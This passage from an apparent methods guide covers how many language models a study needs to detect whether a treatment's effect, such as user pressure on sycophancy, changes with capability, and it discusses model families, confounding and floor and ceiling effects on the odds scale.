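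The correlation between a model's accuracy and the effect of pressure is −0.06. The fitted effect falls by 0.7 points from the least accurate model to the most accurate, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −17 to +15 points. The effect could therefore vanish or more than double across these models. With this scatter and these accuracies, the study would need a change of about 22 points, twice the average effect, to have 80% power.

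Jittham's other comparisons don't support the claim in the abstract either. The effect averages 11.3 points in the three reasoning models and 11.0 in the other three. For Anthropic and DeepSeek, the reasoning model moved less than its partner. Only OpenAI's pair fits the claim, and GPT-4.1 already called 92.5% of reviews genuine before any pressure, so it had little room to move. (The same six models look different on the odds scale; see "Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale".)

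With only six models, the correlation also depends heavily on one of them, GPT-4.1. Without it, the correlation changes from −0.06 to −0.81, which is the opposite of what the abstract claims. This isn't good evidence for the opposite claim, because even −0.81 isn't significant with five models.

The rest of the paper is more careful than the abstract. The introduction says only that more capable models "sometimes" drift more. An appendix on statistical power explains that a correlation test across six models has very low power, that detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and that a non-significant result is inconclusive. The appendix is about a different correlation, between how often a model calls reviews genuine at the start and how often it abandons correct answers, but the same calculation applies to capability.

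The appendix recommends at least 15 to 20 models for future work. That would be an improvement, but it would give only about 50% to 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.5.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Jittham gives the average effect as 12.8 points, but the effects on the individual models average 11.2, as do the effects on reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reported test statistic (z = 5.72) is close to what a pooled test of an 11.2-point effect would give, so 12.8 is probably a mistake.

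The accuracy results contain a larger discrepancy. Under pressure, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% went from wrong to right. If the first answers were the same in both conditions, accuracy should have fallen by 13.3 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. Errors of this size probably wouldn't eliminate the average effect, which is large, but they might eliminate a slope across six models.

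### Where to get τ, and how to simulate the study

The best source for τ is an earlier study that applied a similar treatment to several models and published the effect on each. Subtracting s² from the variance of these effects around the line gives τ², as in the invented example with twelve models.

Jittham's confidence intervals for the individual models imply an average sampling error of about 4.5 points, if the two conditions are independent. The standard deviation of the effects across the six models is smaller, at 3.9 points, so the best estimate of τ is zero. But a standard deviation estimated from six models is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 9.5 points, and the upper end corresponds to a τ of about 8 points, the value used in the worked design.

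A researcher who planned with a τ of zero could therefore use far too few models. Effects can also vary more than this between models. In Starace's study, the multi-agent scaffold's advantage over ReAct on the harder tasks has a standard deviation of 11 points across five models, which includes sampling error. If there is no earlier study, a pilot with five or six models can at least rule out very large values of τ. Planning with several values, such as 4, 8 and 12 points, is safer than planning with one estimate.

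Formulas are enough for a regular design, but a simulation can use the real capability scores and the exact analysis that the researcher plans to run. The steps are:

1. List the models that the study could actually test, with their capability scores.
2. Decide on the smallest change in the effect that would matter in practice, and convert it into a slope.
3. Choose a low, a middle and a high value of τ.
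4. Give each simulated model a true effect. This is the average effect, plus the slope times the model's distance from the mean capability, plus a random draw with standard deviation τ.
5. Turn the true effects into data. The simplest way is to add a second random draw with standard deviation s. A better way is to give each model a rate with and without the treatment and draw a yes or no for every conversation, because models with rates near 0% or 100% then behave realistically.
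6. If the capability scores are unreliable, add a random error to each before the analysis.
7. Run the planned analysis on the simulated data and record whether the slope is significant.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 at least 10,000 times. The share of significant slopes in the intended direction is the power, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points when power is near 80%.
9. Set the slope to zero and repeat. About 5% of the slopes should now be significant. If the share is much higher, the analysis probably treats the prompts as the sample instead of the models.

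The size of the change in step 2 has to come from outside the data. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus study on medical reviews, states that researchers should never calculate power from the moderator's observed effect. This rule also applies to power calculated after a study. If the test had high power for the smallest change that matters and still found nothing, a change of that size is unlikely.

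Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, used a simulation to work out how large a future field study would need to be. The paper is about software teams that adopt AI tools, so capability here means a team's capability, such as the quality of its tests and its capacity to review code. Alenezi simulated 5,000 teams over a year and ran each adopting team a second time without the tools to get the true effect of adoption on that team.

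In the simulation, the tools raised the failure rate of software releases by an average of 4.1 percentage points. The increase was 5.6 points in the less capable teams and 2.8 in the more capable ones. Alenezi then drew 300 random panels of each size and analysed them as a field researcher would.

| Teams in the panel | Power for the average effect | Power for the difference between more and less capable teams |
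|---|---|---|
| 48 | 89% | unstable estimate |
| 192 | not needed | 61% |
| 384 | not needed | 91% |

Detecting the difference took eight times as many teams as detecting the average effect with about the same power. This is close to the factor of 9 that the formula from "Why an interaction needs four times the sample, and sometimes sixteen" gives for effects of 5.6 and 2.8 points. Alenezi warns that a real study would need still more teams, because the simulation assumes perfect measurement and known adoption dates. The simulated effects follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence about real teams.

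### What medical researchers learned from meta-regression

The closest established method is meta-regression. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of the same question, such as clinical trials of one drug. A meta-regression tests whether the effect in each trial depends on some feature of the trial, called a moderator, such as the dose. Each trial corresponds to a model on a ladder, its participants to the prompts, and τ is the standard deviation of true effects among trials with the same moderator value.

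Hedges and Pigott (2004), in *The Power of Statistical Tests for Moderators in Meta-Analysis*, gave methods for calculating the power of such tests. Griffin (2021), in *Calculating statistical power for meta-analysis using metapower*, implemented these methods in free software. To compare groups of studies, a user enters the expected effect in each group, the number of studies, the number of participants per study and the variation between studies. For a ladder, the groups could be weak and strong models. If capability is continuous, the calculation also requires each model's score, which is another reason to simulate.

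Griffin notes that power is lower when the researcher can't estimate τ precisely, as is usual with few studies. According to work Griffin cites, the median meta-analysis includes only three.

Hempel, Miles and colleagues (2013), in *Risk of bias*, measured the power of meta-regression in 1.5 million simulated meta-analyses. They wanted to know why analyses so rarely find that a trial's quality affects its result, although there are good reasons to expect it. They varied the number of trials (5 to 200), the number of participants per trial (20 to 500), τ, and the moderator's effect. Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the outcome.

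When trials differed only in the moderator, power depended on the total number of participants. Twenty trials with 500 participants each gave as much power as 100 trials with 100 each. Once the trials also differed for other reasons, the number of trials mattered far more. The next table shows their results for a moderator effect of 0.2 and a τ² of 0.1, with half the trials in each group. The last column gives the power from the formula for a ladder with half the models at each end, where the standard error is 2v/√K.

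| Trials | Participants per trial | Power in the simulation | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45% | 45% |
| 50 | 500 | 55% | 57% |
| 100 | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 200 | 50 | 95% | 96% |

The formula matches the simulation if the number of participants means the number in each arm of a trial. Making every trial ten times as large raised power by 10 percentage points, while doubling the number of trials raised it by 30. The simulation estimated τ from the data, as a real analysis has to, and the formula still gave nearly the right power, which is reassuring for ladders.

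Hempel and colleagues also applied their method to 200 real trials. In that dataset, 92% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would explain, compared with 88% (64/73) in the worked design for the ladder. They estimated that detecting a moderator effect of 0.2, which they consider substantial, would take more than 200 trials. For an effect of 0.1, 800 trials gave only 75% power.

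*Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (2026) reports that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to systematic reviews in medicine, recommends at least ten studies for each moderator in a regression and warns that ten may not be enough. The reviews that paper examined had a median of 12 studies and 4 moderators.

Ten models would be far too few in the worked design. If they are evenly spaced in capability, the power to detect a 10-point change is about 18%. The rule may keep researchers from fitting a line to almost no data, but they still need a power calculation.

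Testing several moderators on a small set of studies also raises the chance of a false positive. *The efficacy of fish oil supplements in the treatment of depression* criticizes a meta-analysis that ran nine meta-regressions on 13 trials. The meta-analysis had concluded that the supplements work especially well in patients who take antidepressants (p = 0.044) and at higher doses of one fatty acid (p = 0.009). If none of the nine moderators mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 37%. Correcting for nine tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/9, or about 0.006, so neither result is significant.

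A researcher with a dozen language models can easily run a dozen tests, because capability, release date, parameter count, price and reasoning ability are all plausible moderators and each has several possible measures. Choosing one moderator and one measure before collecting the data avoids a correction for multiple tests, which would reduce power that is already low with so few models.

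## Why related models count for less than their number

The sample sizes in "How many models the test needs" assume unrelated models, but most ladders consist largely of related ones, such as three sizes of Claude or several open models built on the same base. If a treatment works unusually well on one model, it probably does on related models too, so another model from the same family adds less information than one from a new family.

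A family here means models that share a developer, a base model or a line of distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). Models in a family often share much of their training data and the feedback that shaped their behaviour. This could explain why the multi-agent scaffold Starace tested helped all three Claude models more than the models from Google and OpenAI.

Some models are related in ways that are not public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models from one public leaderboard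 and warned that many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are.

### The effective number of models

Let ρ be the correlation between the measured effects of two siblings of equal capability. (In "How widely the models must differ in capability", the same letter stood for the reliability of capability scores.) The variance of one model's effect around the line, v² = τ² + s², then has a part ρv² that the whole family shares and a part (1 − ρ)v² that belongs to the single model. With K models in families of m, the shared part averages out over only K/m families:

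variance of the average effect = ρv²/(K/m) + (1 − ρ)v²/K = (v²/K) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is called the design effect, and Temkit used the same formula for repeated measurements. Dividing K by it gives the effective number of models. For 24 models in four families of six, with a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 24 models give as much information about the average effect as about 7 unrelated ones (24/3.5). With τ = 8 and s = 3, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 1.7 for 24 unrelated models.

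| Models | Design effect | Effective number for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 unrelated | 1 | 24 |
| 24 in 12 families of 2 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 24 in 8 families of 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 in 4 families of 6 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 48 in 4 families of 12 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Doubling the number of models in each of the four families barely increases the effective number of models, which can never exceed the number of families divided by ρ (8 here).

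The ρ of 0.5 is only an illustration. The 24 models in four families would count as 12 unrelated models if ρ were 0.2, and as about 5 if it were 0.8. A study with four families can't estimate ρ well, so it is safer to plan with several values, as with τ.

### Siblings can sharpen the slope

Suppose a prompt works 6 points better on all of one developer's models than their capability would predict. Those 6 points distort the average effect, but they cancel out when we subtract the effect on the developer's weakest model from the effect on its strongest. If all families have the same mean capability, so that capability varies only within them, the family part drops out of the slope entirely:

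variance of the slope = (1 − ρ)v²/(K·S²)

With a ρ of 0.5, the 24 related models then estimate the slope as precisely as 48 unrelated ones. At the other extreme, capability differs only between families, so the slope estimate comes entirely from comparing families, and its variance is multiplied by the full design effect of 3.5.

Most ladders lie in between. The next table gives the number of unrelated models that would estimate the slope as precisely as 24 models in four families of six. The analyst can fit an ordinary line through all the models, compare models only within families by giving each family its own intercept, or combine comparisons within and between families in a mixed model with a random intercept for each family.

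| Share of the variance in capability that lies between families | Ordinary line | Siblings only | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 25% | 19 | 36 | 38 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 | 27 |
| 75% | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 100% | 7 | no estimate | 7 |

An ordinary regression also gives the wrong standard error. The standard error is about a third too large if capability varies only within families, and far too small if capability varies only between them. In the second case, a test at the 5% level finds a significant slope about a third of the time when the true slope is zero.

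Four versions of GPT-5.4 provide less information about the average effect than two unrelated models would. But they can provide as much information as eight unrelated models about how the effect changes with capability (the slope), provided that the slope is the same in every family.

The mixed model in the table also assumes that the slope within families equals the slope between them, which may be false. Suppose the prompt's effect falls by 2 points for every 10 points of capability within each family, because stronger models in a family are harder to steer. Suppose also that the developers of the strongest models train them to follow system prompts more closely, so that the average effect in a family rises by 2 points for every 10 points of the family's mean capability. An ordinary regression line through all the models could then be flat. To separate the two slopes, the analyst can enter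 each family's mean capability and each model's distance from that mean as separate variables.

The between-family slope is usually very uncertain. With four families it has two degrees of freedom, so it must lie at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant.

### When each family has its own slope

The effect may also change with capability at a different rate, or slope, in each family. A claim about models in general then concerns the average slope across families, so the sample size is the number of families. Suppose a researcher measures the slopes of four families so precisely that sampling error is negligible, and finds slopes of −5, −3, −1 and +1 points per 10 points of capability. The average is −2, with a standard error of 1.3 points and three degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.22. Testing more models from the same four families wouldn't reduce the standard error, because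 it comes from the differences between families.

If the standard deviation of the slopes across families equals the average slope, a test needs ten families to reach 80% power. If it is twice the average slope, the test needs 34 families.

Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence on how much slopes vary, though for benchmark scores instead of treatment effects. They related scores to the logarithm of model size and let the slope differ between architectures, contributors, benchmarks and kinds of tuning. The standard deviation of the slopes across all these groupings was almost as large as the average slope. But when they estimated a general ability from the individual answers and controlled for contributor and tuning, the slope for that ability was very stable. Slopes for a narrow outcome, such as the effect of one prompt on sycophancy, seem more likely to vary as the slopes for benchmark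 scores did.

Parikh's study of tag questions covered 106 models from only six families, and the effect moved in the same direction in five of them. If the sixth is counted as moving the other way, a sign test on the families gives a p-value of 0.22. With fewer than six families, that test can't reach significance even if the effect moves the same way in all of them.

For a fixed number of models, the best design uses many families, each with one weak and one strong model. Twelve such pairs estimate a common slope as precisely as four families of six models with the same within-family spread in capability, and they provide twelve slopes to compare instead of four.

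### The same problem with species and languages

Biologists faced this problem when they compared traits across species. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) considers a regression of brain size on body size in eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. The regression appears to have six degrees of freedom, but the true number is closer to two, so the test gives significant slopes too often.

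Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. An ordinary regression on simulated data found a significant slope even though there was no relationship within either group. The slope came from the difference between the two groups' means, since a line can always be fitted through two points. He calculated that the 40 species were worth about three independent data points. A set of 20 old models from one developer and 20 new ones from another would have the same weakness.

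Felsenstein also showed that neither rank correlations nor random sampling solves the problem. Rank correlations are almost as vulnerable as ordinary ones. And if two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, a random sample of 50 from the 200 still contains only two independent cases.

His solution was to analyse the differences between related species. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. The analyst records that difference, replaces the pair with an estimate of its ancestor, and compares the ancestor with its own nearest relative. Repeating this turns n species into n − 1 independent differences, which the analyst scales by the time over which they arose. Comparing siblings on a model ladder is the first step of this method.

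The later steps are harder to transfer. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) note in their history of the method, *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, that it requires a detailed family tree and a specific model of how traits change. Felsenstein assumed that traits drift at random, whereas developers change their models on purpose. He allowed one exception for traits that respond almost instantly to current conditions instead of being inherited. If a developer sets a behaviour afresh in every release, ancestry may matter little, but a researcher would have to check this first.

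Developers rarely publish enough information to draw a family tree of models. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs one from the models' outputs by treating each context as a gene and the text a model generates in it as a variant of that gene. The method recovered known families and sub-families without information about training, so it could help researchers group models whose origins are secret.

A simpler response is to keep one model per family. In *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, Macklin-Cordes (2022) objects to keeping one language per family in linguistics because it discards most of the data and still doesn't make the remaining languages independent. For a ladder, keeping one model per family would also remove comparisons between models in the same family, which are the most useful for estimating the slope.

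Linguists have also found that a random intercept for each family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the structure inside the family (*Computational Typology*, 2025). Two versions of GPT-5.4 are presumably more alike than either is to GPT-4, but a single intercept for OpenAI treats all three pairs as equally similar.

### Models from different developers also resemble each other

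Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Coming from the same company raised agreement on that leaderboard by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On the first leaderboard, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5.

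Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the two accuracies and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

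Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the design effect, an average of the three models' forecasts is worth about 1.2 independent forecasts.

These correlations describe whether two models fail on the same questions, so they don't estimate ρ, which describes whether a treatment works unusually well on both. Anything that all models share leaves the slope unchanged, but it limits conclusions about future models built very differently.

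Models become more similar as they become more capable, which is more worrying for a ladder. If the strongest models from all developers share a quirk that weaker models lack, they behave like one family at the top of the ladder. The quirk then looks like an effect of capability, and adding models from more developers doesn't fix this.

### What else changes with capability

Researchers can't assign capability at random, and a more capable model is usually also newer, often larger, and more likely to have had reasoning training and extensive safety training. Huey and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a partly invented study of how mammals adapt to diving, in which a physiologist compares the heart of a muskrat, which lives in water, with that of a guinea pig, which doesn't. But the muskrat is also wild and lives at low altitude, while the guinea pig is domesticated and comes from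 high altitude, and their ancestors separated tens of millions of years ago. Any of these differences could explain a difference between their hearts.

Suppose newer safety training makes a prompt 4 points less useful each year, and capability has no effect. The best available ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so across successive record-holders the prompt would lose about 2.9 points of usefulness for every 10 ECI points. This pattern would be real among these models, but it would be caused by safety training rather than capability.

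The usual remedy is to add release date to the regression. The slope then depends only on differences in capability that release date doesn't explain, and its variance rises by the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation = 1/(1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in capability that the other variables explain. If capability and release date correlate at 0.9, R² is 0.81 and the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), is 5.3. The standard error is then 2.3 times as large, and detecting a 10-point change takes roughly 360 evenly spaced models instead of 69.

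Controlling for a variable that is closely correlated with capability can leave very little variation in capability for estimating the effect. On the ladder from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the usable capability spread from 11.4 to 5.0 points. A correlation of 0.98 would reduce it to 2.3 points, and if the capability scores have an error of 2 points, most of the remaining variance would be error.

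van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, simulated regressions with 100 to 100,000 observations. With 100 observations, which is more than almost any ladder has, even an inflation factor below 2 markedly reduced power. With 50,000 or more, a factor of 50 did little harm. They therefore advise against fixed cut-offs such as 4 or 10. They also warn that dropping a relevant variable to lower the factor can bias the estimate, as leaving out safety training does in the example above.

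Models whose capability and release date are less closely linked are a better choice. The ladder of weak and strong models from 2026 has a spread of 6.4 points, more than the 5.0 left on the much wider ladder after controlling for release date. Sibling models released together are useful for the same reason, though they still differ in size and sometimes in training. Siblings from successive generations don't solve the problem, because the later one is both newer and more capable.

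Whether the control is needed depends on the claim. A laboratory that only wants to predict whether a mitigation will work on its next flagship model can use the combined trend, as long as capability, safety training and the other factors keep changing together. Researchers who claim that capability itself weakens the mitigation have to separate its effect from those of the other factors. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models, accordingly reports its capability trends with less confidence than its effects on individual models.

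### Ladders trained on one recipe

Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, is a widely used suite of models in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same English texts for the same number of steps. Differences in developer, data or release date therefore can't explain a trend across sizes. But the original suite has only one training run per size, so a difference between two sizes could also be due to chance in training.

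van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs for each of the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Each run had a different random seed, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the training data. If a researcher measured a treatment's effect on all ten runs of one size, their standard deviation, after removing sampling error, would show how much of τ comes from chance in training. It would be a minimum for an ordinary ladder, where models also differ in data, architecture and safety training.

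van der Wal and colleagues measured performance instead of treatment effects, so their results say little directly about τ. Overall accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Individual answers were much less so, with an agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An effect averaged over hundreds of prompts might therefore vary little between seeds even if the effect on a single prompt varies a lot. Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable tests.

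Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters performed unusually badly after sudden jumps in their training error. If these ten runs are typical, the largest model in a ladder with one run per size has a one in five chance of being such a failure. A treatment tested on that ladder might then appear to stop working at the largest size.

Extra seeds add limited information, however, because all runs of one size share the same settings. They act like related models of equal capability, so the full design effect applies to the slope. With a ρ of 0.5, the 50 runs count as about nine unrelated models. Training two seeds at each of 25 sizes, which is also 50 runs, would count as about 33.

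Some evidence suggests that results from small models carry over to larger ones. van der Wal and colleagues measured how models' internal representations of language changed during training, and found average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes. But this evidence also stops at 410 million parameters, and even the largest of these models did no better than guessing on four of the eight benchmarks.

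These models also lack the training in following instructions and avoiding harm that current chatbots receive. A prompt that tells a model not to be sycophantic can hardly work on a model that doesn't follow instructions, so a flat slope on this ladder would tell us little about frontier models. A clear slope would be good evidence that size changes the effect under this recipe. But all 50 runs belong to one family, so they provide only one slope, and models trained with other recipes may have different slopes.

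## Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Most of the calculations so far measure effects in percentage points. On another scale, the same data can have a different slope or none at all. Suppose a scaffold doubles the odds that a model solves a task, where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A model that succeeds half the time has odds of 1, and doubling them raises its success rate to 66.7%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9, and doubling them raises its success rate to only 94.7%.

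| Success rate without the scaffold | Success rate with it | Effect (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 2 |
| 70% | 82.4% | 12.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 2 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 2 |

If these four models form a ladder, the scaffold's effect in points almost disappears as capability rises, but the odds ratio (the odds with the scaffold divided by the odds without it) stays the same. Conversely, a scaffold that adds 10 points for every model has an odds ratio of 1.5 for a model that starts at 50% and 3.4 for one that starts at 85%.

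### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

The direction of an interaction can depend on the scale too. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, simulated 10,000 employees, some of whom took part in a mentoring programme meant to reduce quitting. Mentoring lowered the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among people working on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among people working remotely. The drop in percentage points was about four times as large for on-site workers. But the risk of quitting fell by 76% for remote workers and 30% for on-site workers, and the odds also fell proportionally more for remote workers.

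Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem for memory research. Psychologists measure how often people answer correctly, but they want to know how much information people have retained, and the relation between the two may be curved. He took a hypothetical result in which accuracy fell faster in one condition than in another, and drew four possible relations between accuracy and information. Under two of them, information was also lost faster in that condition. Under the third, it was lost at the same rate in both conditions, and under the fourth, it was lost more slowly in that condition.

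An interaction is removable if some change of scale that keeps all the rates in the same order can abolish it. A crossover interaction is one that no such change can abolish. With two models, we can tell them apart by comparing the ranges over which the treatment moves each model:

- If a prompt lowers sycophancy from 60% to 30% in one model and from 50% to 40% in the other, the second range lies inside the first. The first change is then larger on every scale, so this is a crossover interaction.
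- If the prompt lowers sycophancy from 60% to 40% in one model and from 30% to 20% in the other, neither range contains the other. Some scale makes the two changes equal, so the interaction is removable.
- If the prompt lowers sycophancy in one model and raises it in the other, the interaction is always a crossover.

The first case is a crossover by Loftus's definition, even though the prompt helps both models. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines cross or touch with either variable on the horizontal axis. Here they cross when the two prompt conditions are on that axis, because the model that is more sycophantic without the prompt is the less sycophantic one with it.

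*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always ambiguous in this way. For example, if a prompt reduces sycophancy by 15 points in one model and 25 in the other, the interaction is 5 points by Yates's convention and the average effect is 20. If the two models' average rates differ by more than 5 points, the interaction is the smallest effect and a change of scale can remove it. Mitigations that work on every model but weaken slowly as capability rises will usually produce interactions of this kind, and these need the largest samples.

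Floors and ceilings are the most familiar cause of interactions that depend on the choice of scale, but Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that the problem is more general. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, but they save different amounts of time, even though no floor or ceiling is involved. A study of how long agents take to finish tasks could have the same problem.

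### The six sycophancy models in odds

In Jittham's study, six models judged hotel reviews with and without pressure from the user. The next table gives the effect of the pressure on how often each model called a review genuine. The intervals assume that the two conditions are independent.

| Model | Effect (points) | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15 | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
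| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| o3 | 11 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.9 to 5.6 |

GPT-4.1 has the smallest effect in points but the largest in odds, because its rise from 92.5% to 96.5% was near the ceiling. Its effect is 8.6 points below the average of the other five models, or 2.8 standard errors. On the odds scale, it is only half a standard error above their average. GPT-4.1 could therefore appear unusually resistant to pressure if the effect is measured in points, but not if it is measured in odds.

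The correlation between accuracy and the effect is −0.06 in points and −0.71 in log odds (p ≈ 0.12). Neither value is significant with six models, but changing the scale makes a flat relationship look steep.

The pressure also left the six models in the same order, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the lowest rate to GPT-4.1 with the highest. So a change of scale can remove any difference between their effects, and on one single scale the pressure moves all six by the same amount.

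Jittham attributes GPT-4.1's small shift to a ceiling, which is plausible, but two other measures in the paper make the odds ratio look less convincing. Cohen's h, a measure of difference that stretches the ends of the percentage scale less than odds do, is again smallest for GPT-4.1, at 0.18 compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for the others. GPT-4.1 also changed the fewest answers under pressure (15.5%, compared with 21% to 34%), and this count has no ceiling at 92.5% because any answer can change. The paper's inconsistent figures make the count somewhat doubtful, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 may really have been harder to sway.

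### When a model is too weak to show the effect

A treatment can't reduce a behaviour that a model never shows, or damage a skill that it doesn't have. Suppose a distraction makes every model lose a third of its correct answers. A model that starts at 75% loses 25 percentage points, and one that starts at 6% loses 2. The slope of this loss against capability reflects how well the models did the task without the distraction, even though both lost the same proportion of their correct answers.

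*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether instructions to reason step by step make models worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Seven models answered 31 questions whose correct answer was "cannot be determined" and 14 control questions with definite answers. On the unanswerable questions, accuracy was 77.1% when models answered directly and 12.7 points lower when they had to reason first. On the controls, it fell by only 1.7 points.

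The table shows the effect of reasoning on accuracy for the unanswerable questions minus its effect for the controls, in log odds. Negative numbers mean that reasoning lowered accuracy more on the unanswerable questions.

| Model | Difference (log odds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | +0.98 | +0.19 to +1.79 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | includes zero |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −2.86 | −3.81 to −1.94 |
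| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.23 | −3.29 to −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −2.92 | −4.05 to −1.81 |
| GPT-4o | −0.89 | −2.15 to +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.80 | −2.09 to +0.48 |

The two weakest models show no penalty. Bogdan places them on a "recognition floor", meaning they are too poor at spotting unanswerable questions to get much worse. If so, a line fitted to all seven models would partly measure which models can do the task at all. Among the other five, the penalty seems to shrink with capability, since it is smaller in GPT-4o and Claude than in the Qwen models. But three of those five are from the same family, so this is very weak evidence of a slope.

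The floor probably isn't the whole explanation. In Bogdan's pilot, Mistral always recognised one question as unanswerable when it answered directly and never did once it had to reason, so its score on that question had room to fall. Bogdan takes Phi-3.5's positive difference to mean that reasoning helps this model, but its accuracy on the controls fell by more than 20 points, which could make the difference positive without any improvement on the unanswerable questions.

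The controls also had a floor problem. In the pilot, Mistral multiplied 47 by 83 correctly in only 1 of 15 attempts, so Bogdan used easier arithmetic questions in the main study. Easier questions suit weak models, but strong models may get nearly all of them right, leaving little room for reasoning to improve their accuracy. When models vary widely in capability, it is hard to find questions that avoid both the floor and the ceiling.

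Using the odds scale doesn't remove a floor set by guessing. On a test with four options, a model that guesses every answer scores 25% on average. Suppose a scaffold doubles the odds that a model can solve a question without guessing. A model that could already solve half the questions goes from 62.5% to 75%, an odds ratio of 1.8. One that could solve 2% of them goes from 26.5% to 27.9%, an odds ratio of under 1.1. The analysis would have to include guessing explicitly to show that the scaffold has the same effect on both models.

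Rating scales cause a similar problem, for example when a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and many get a 10. For such ratings, Rohrer and Arslan recommend ordinal regression or censored regression, which treats a top score as "this high or higher". They also warn that spurious interactions get worse when the moderator strongly affects the outcome. Capability strongly affects many outcomes, and pushes the strongest models' scores towards the end of the scale.

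### What floors and ceilings do to power

As the baseline rate approaches a floor or ceiling, an effect measured in percentage points shrinks faster than its standard error. With 400 conversations per condition, doubling the odds from a baseline of 50% produces an effect of 16.7 points with a standard error of 3.4, a ratio of almost five. From a baseline of 90%, the effect is 4.7 points and the standard error is 1.9, a ratio of 2.5. From 98%, both are about 1 point, and the study would detect the effect only about one time in five.

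Switching to odds doesn't recover the lost information. The effect is the same for every model, at 0.69 in log odds, but its sampling error rises from 0.15 at a baseline of 50% to 0.28 at 90% and 0.61 at 98%. Weighting the models by precision therefore matters more than it does when all the rates are near 50%. If the between-model variation is 0.3 in log odds, the model at 98% should get only about a quarter of the weight of the one at 50%. The models near the ceiling are often the most capable, so giving them little weight also reduces the usable spread in capability.

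When effects are measured in points, the models near the ceiling have the smallest sampling errors. In Jittham's data, the sampling error of GPT-4.1's effect is 2.3 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for the other models. In log odds, its error is about twice as large as theirs. An analysis in points that weights models only by sampling error would therefore give the most weight to the models whose scores had the least room to change.

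### Points, odds or both

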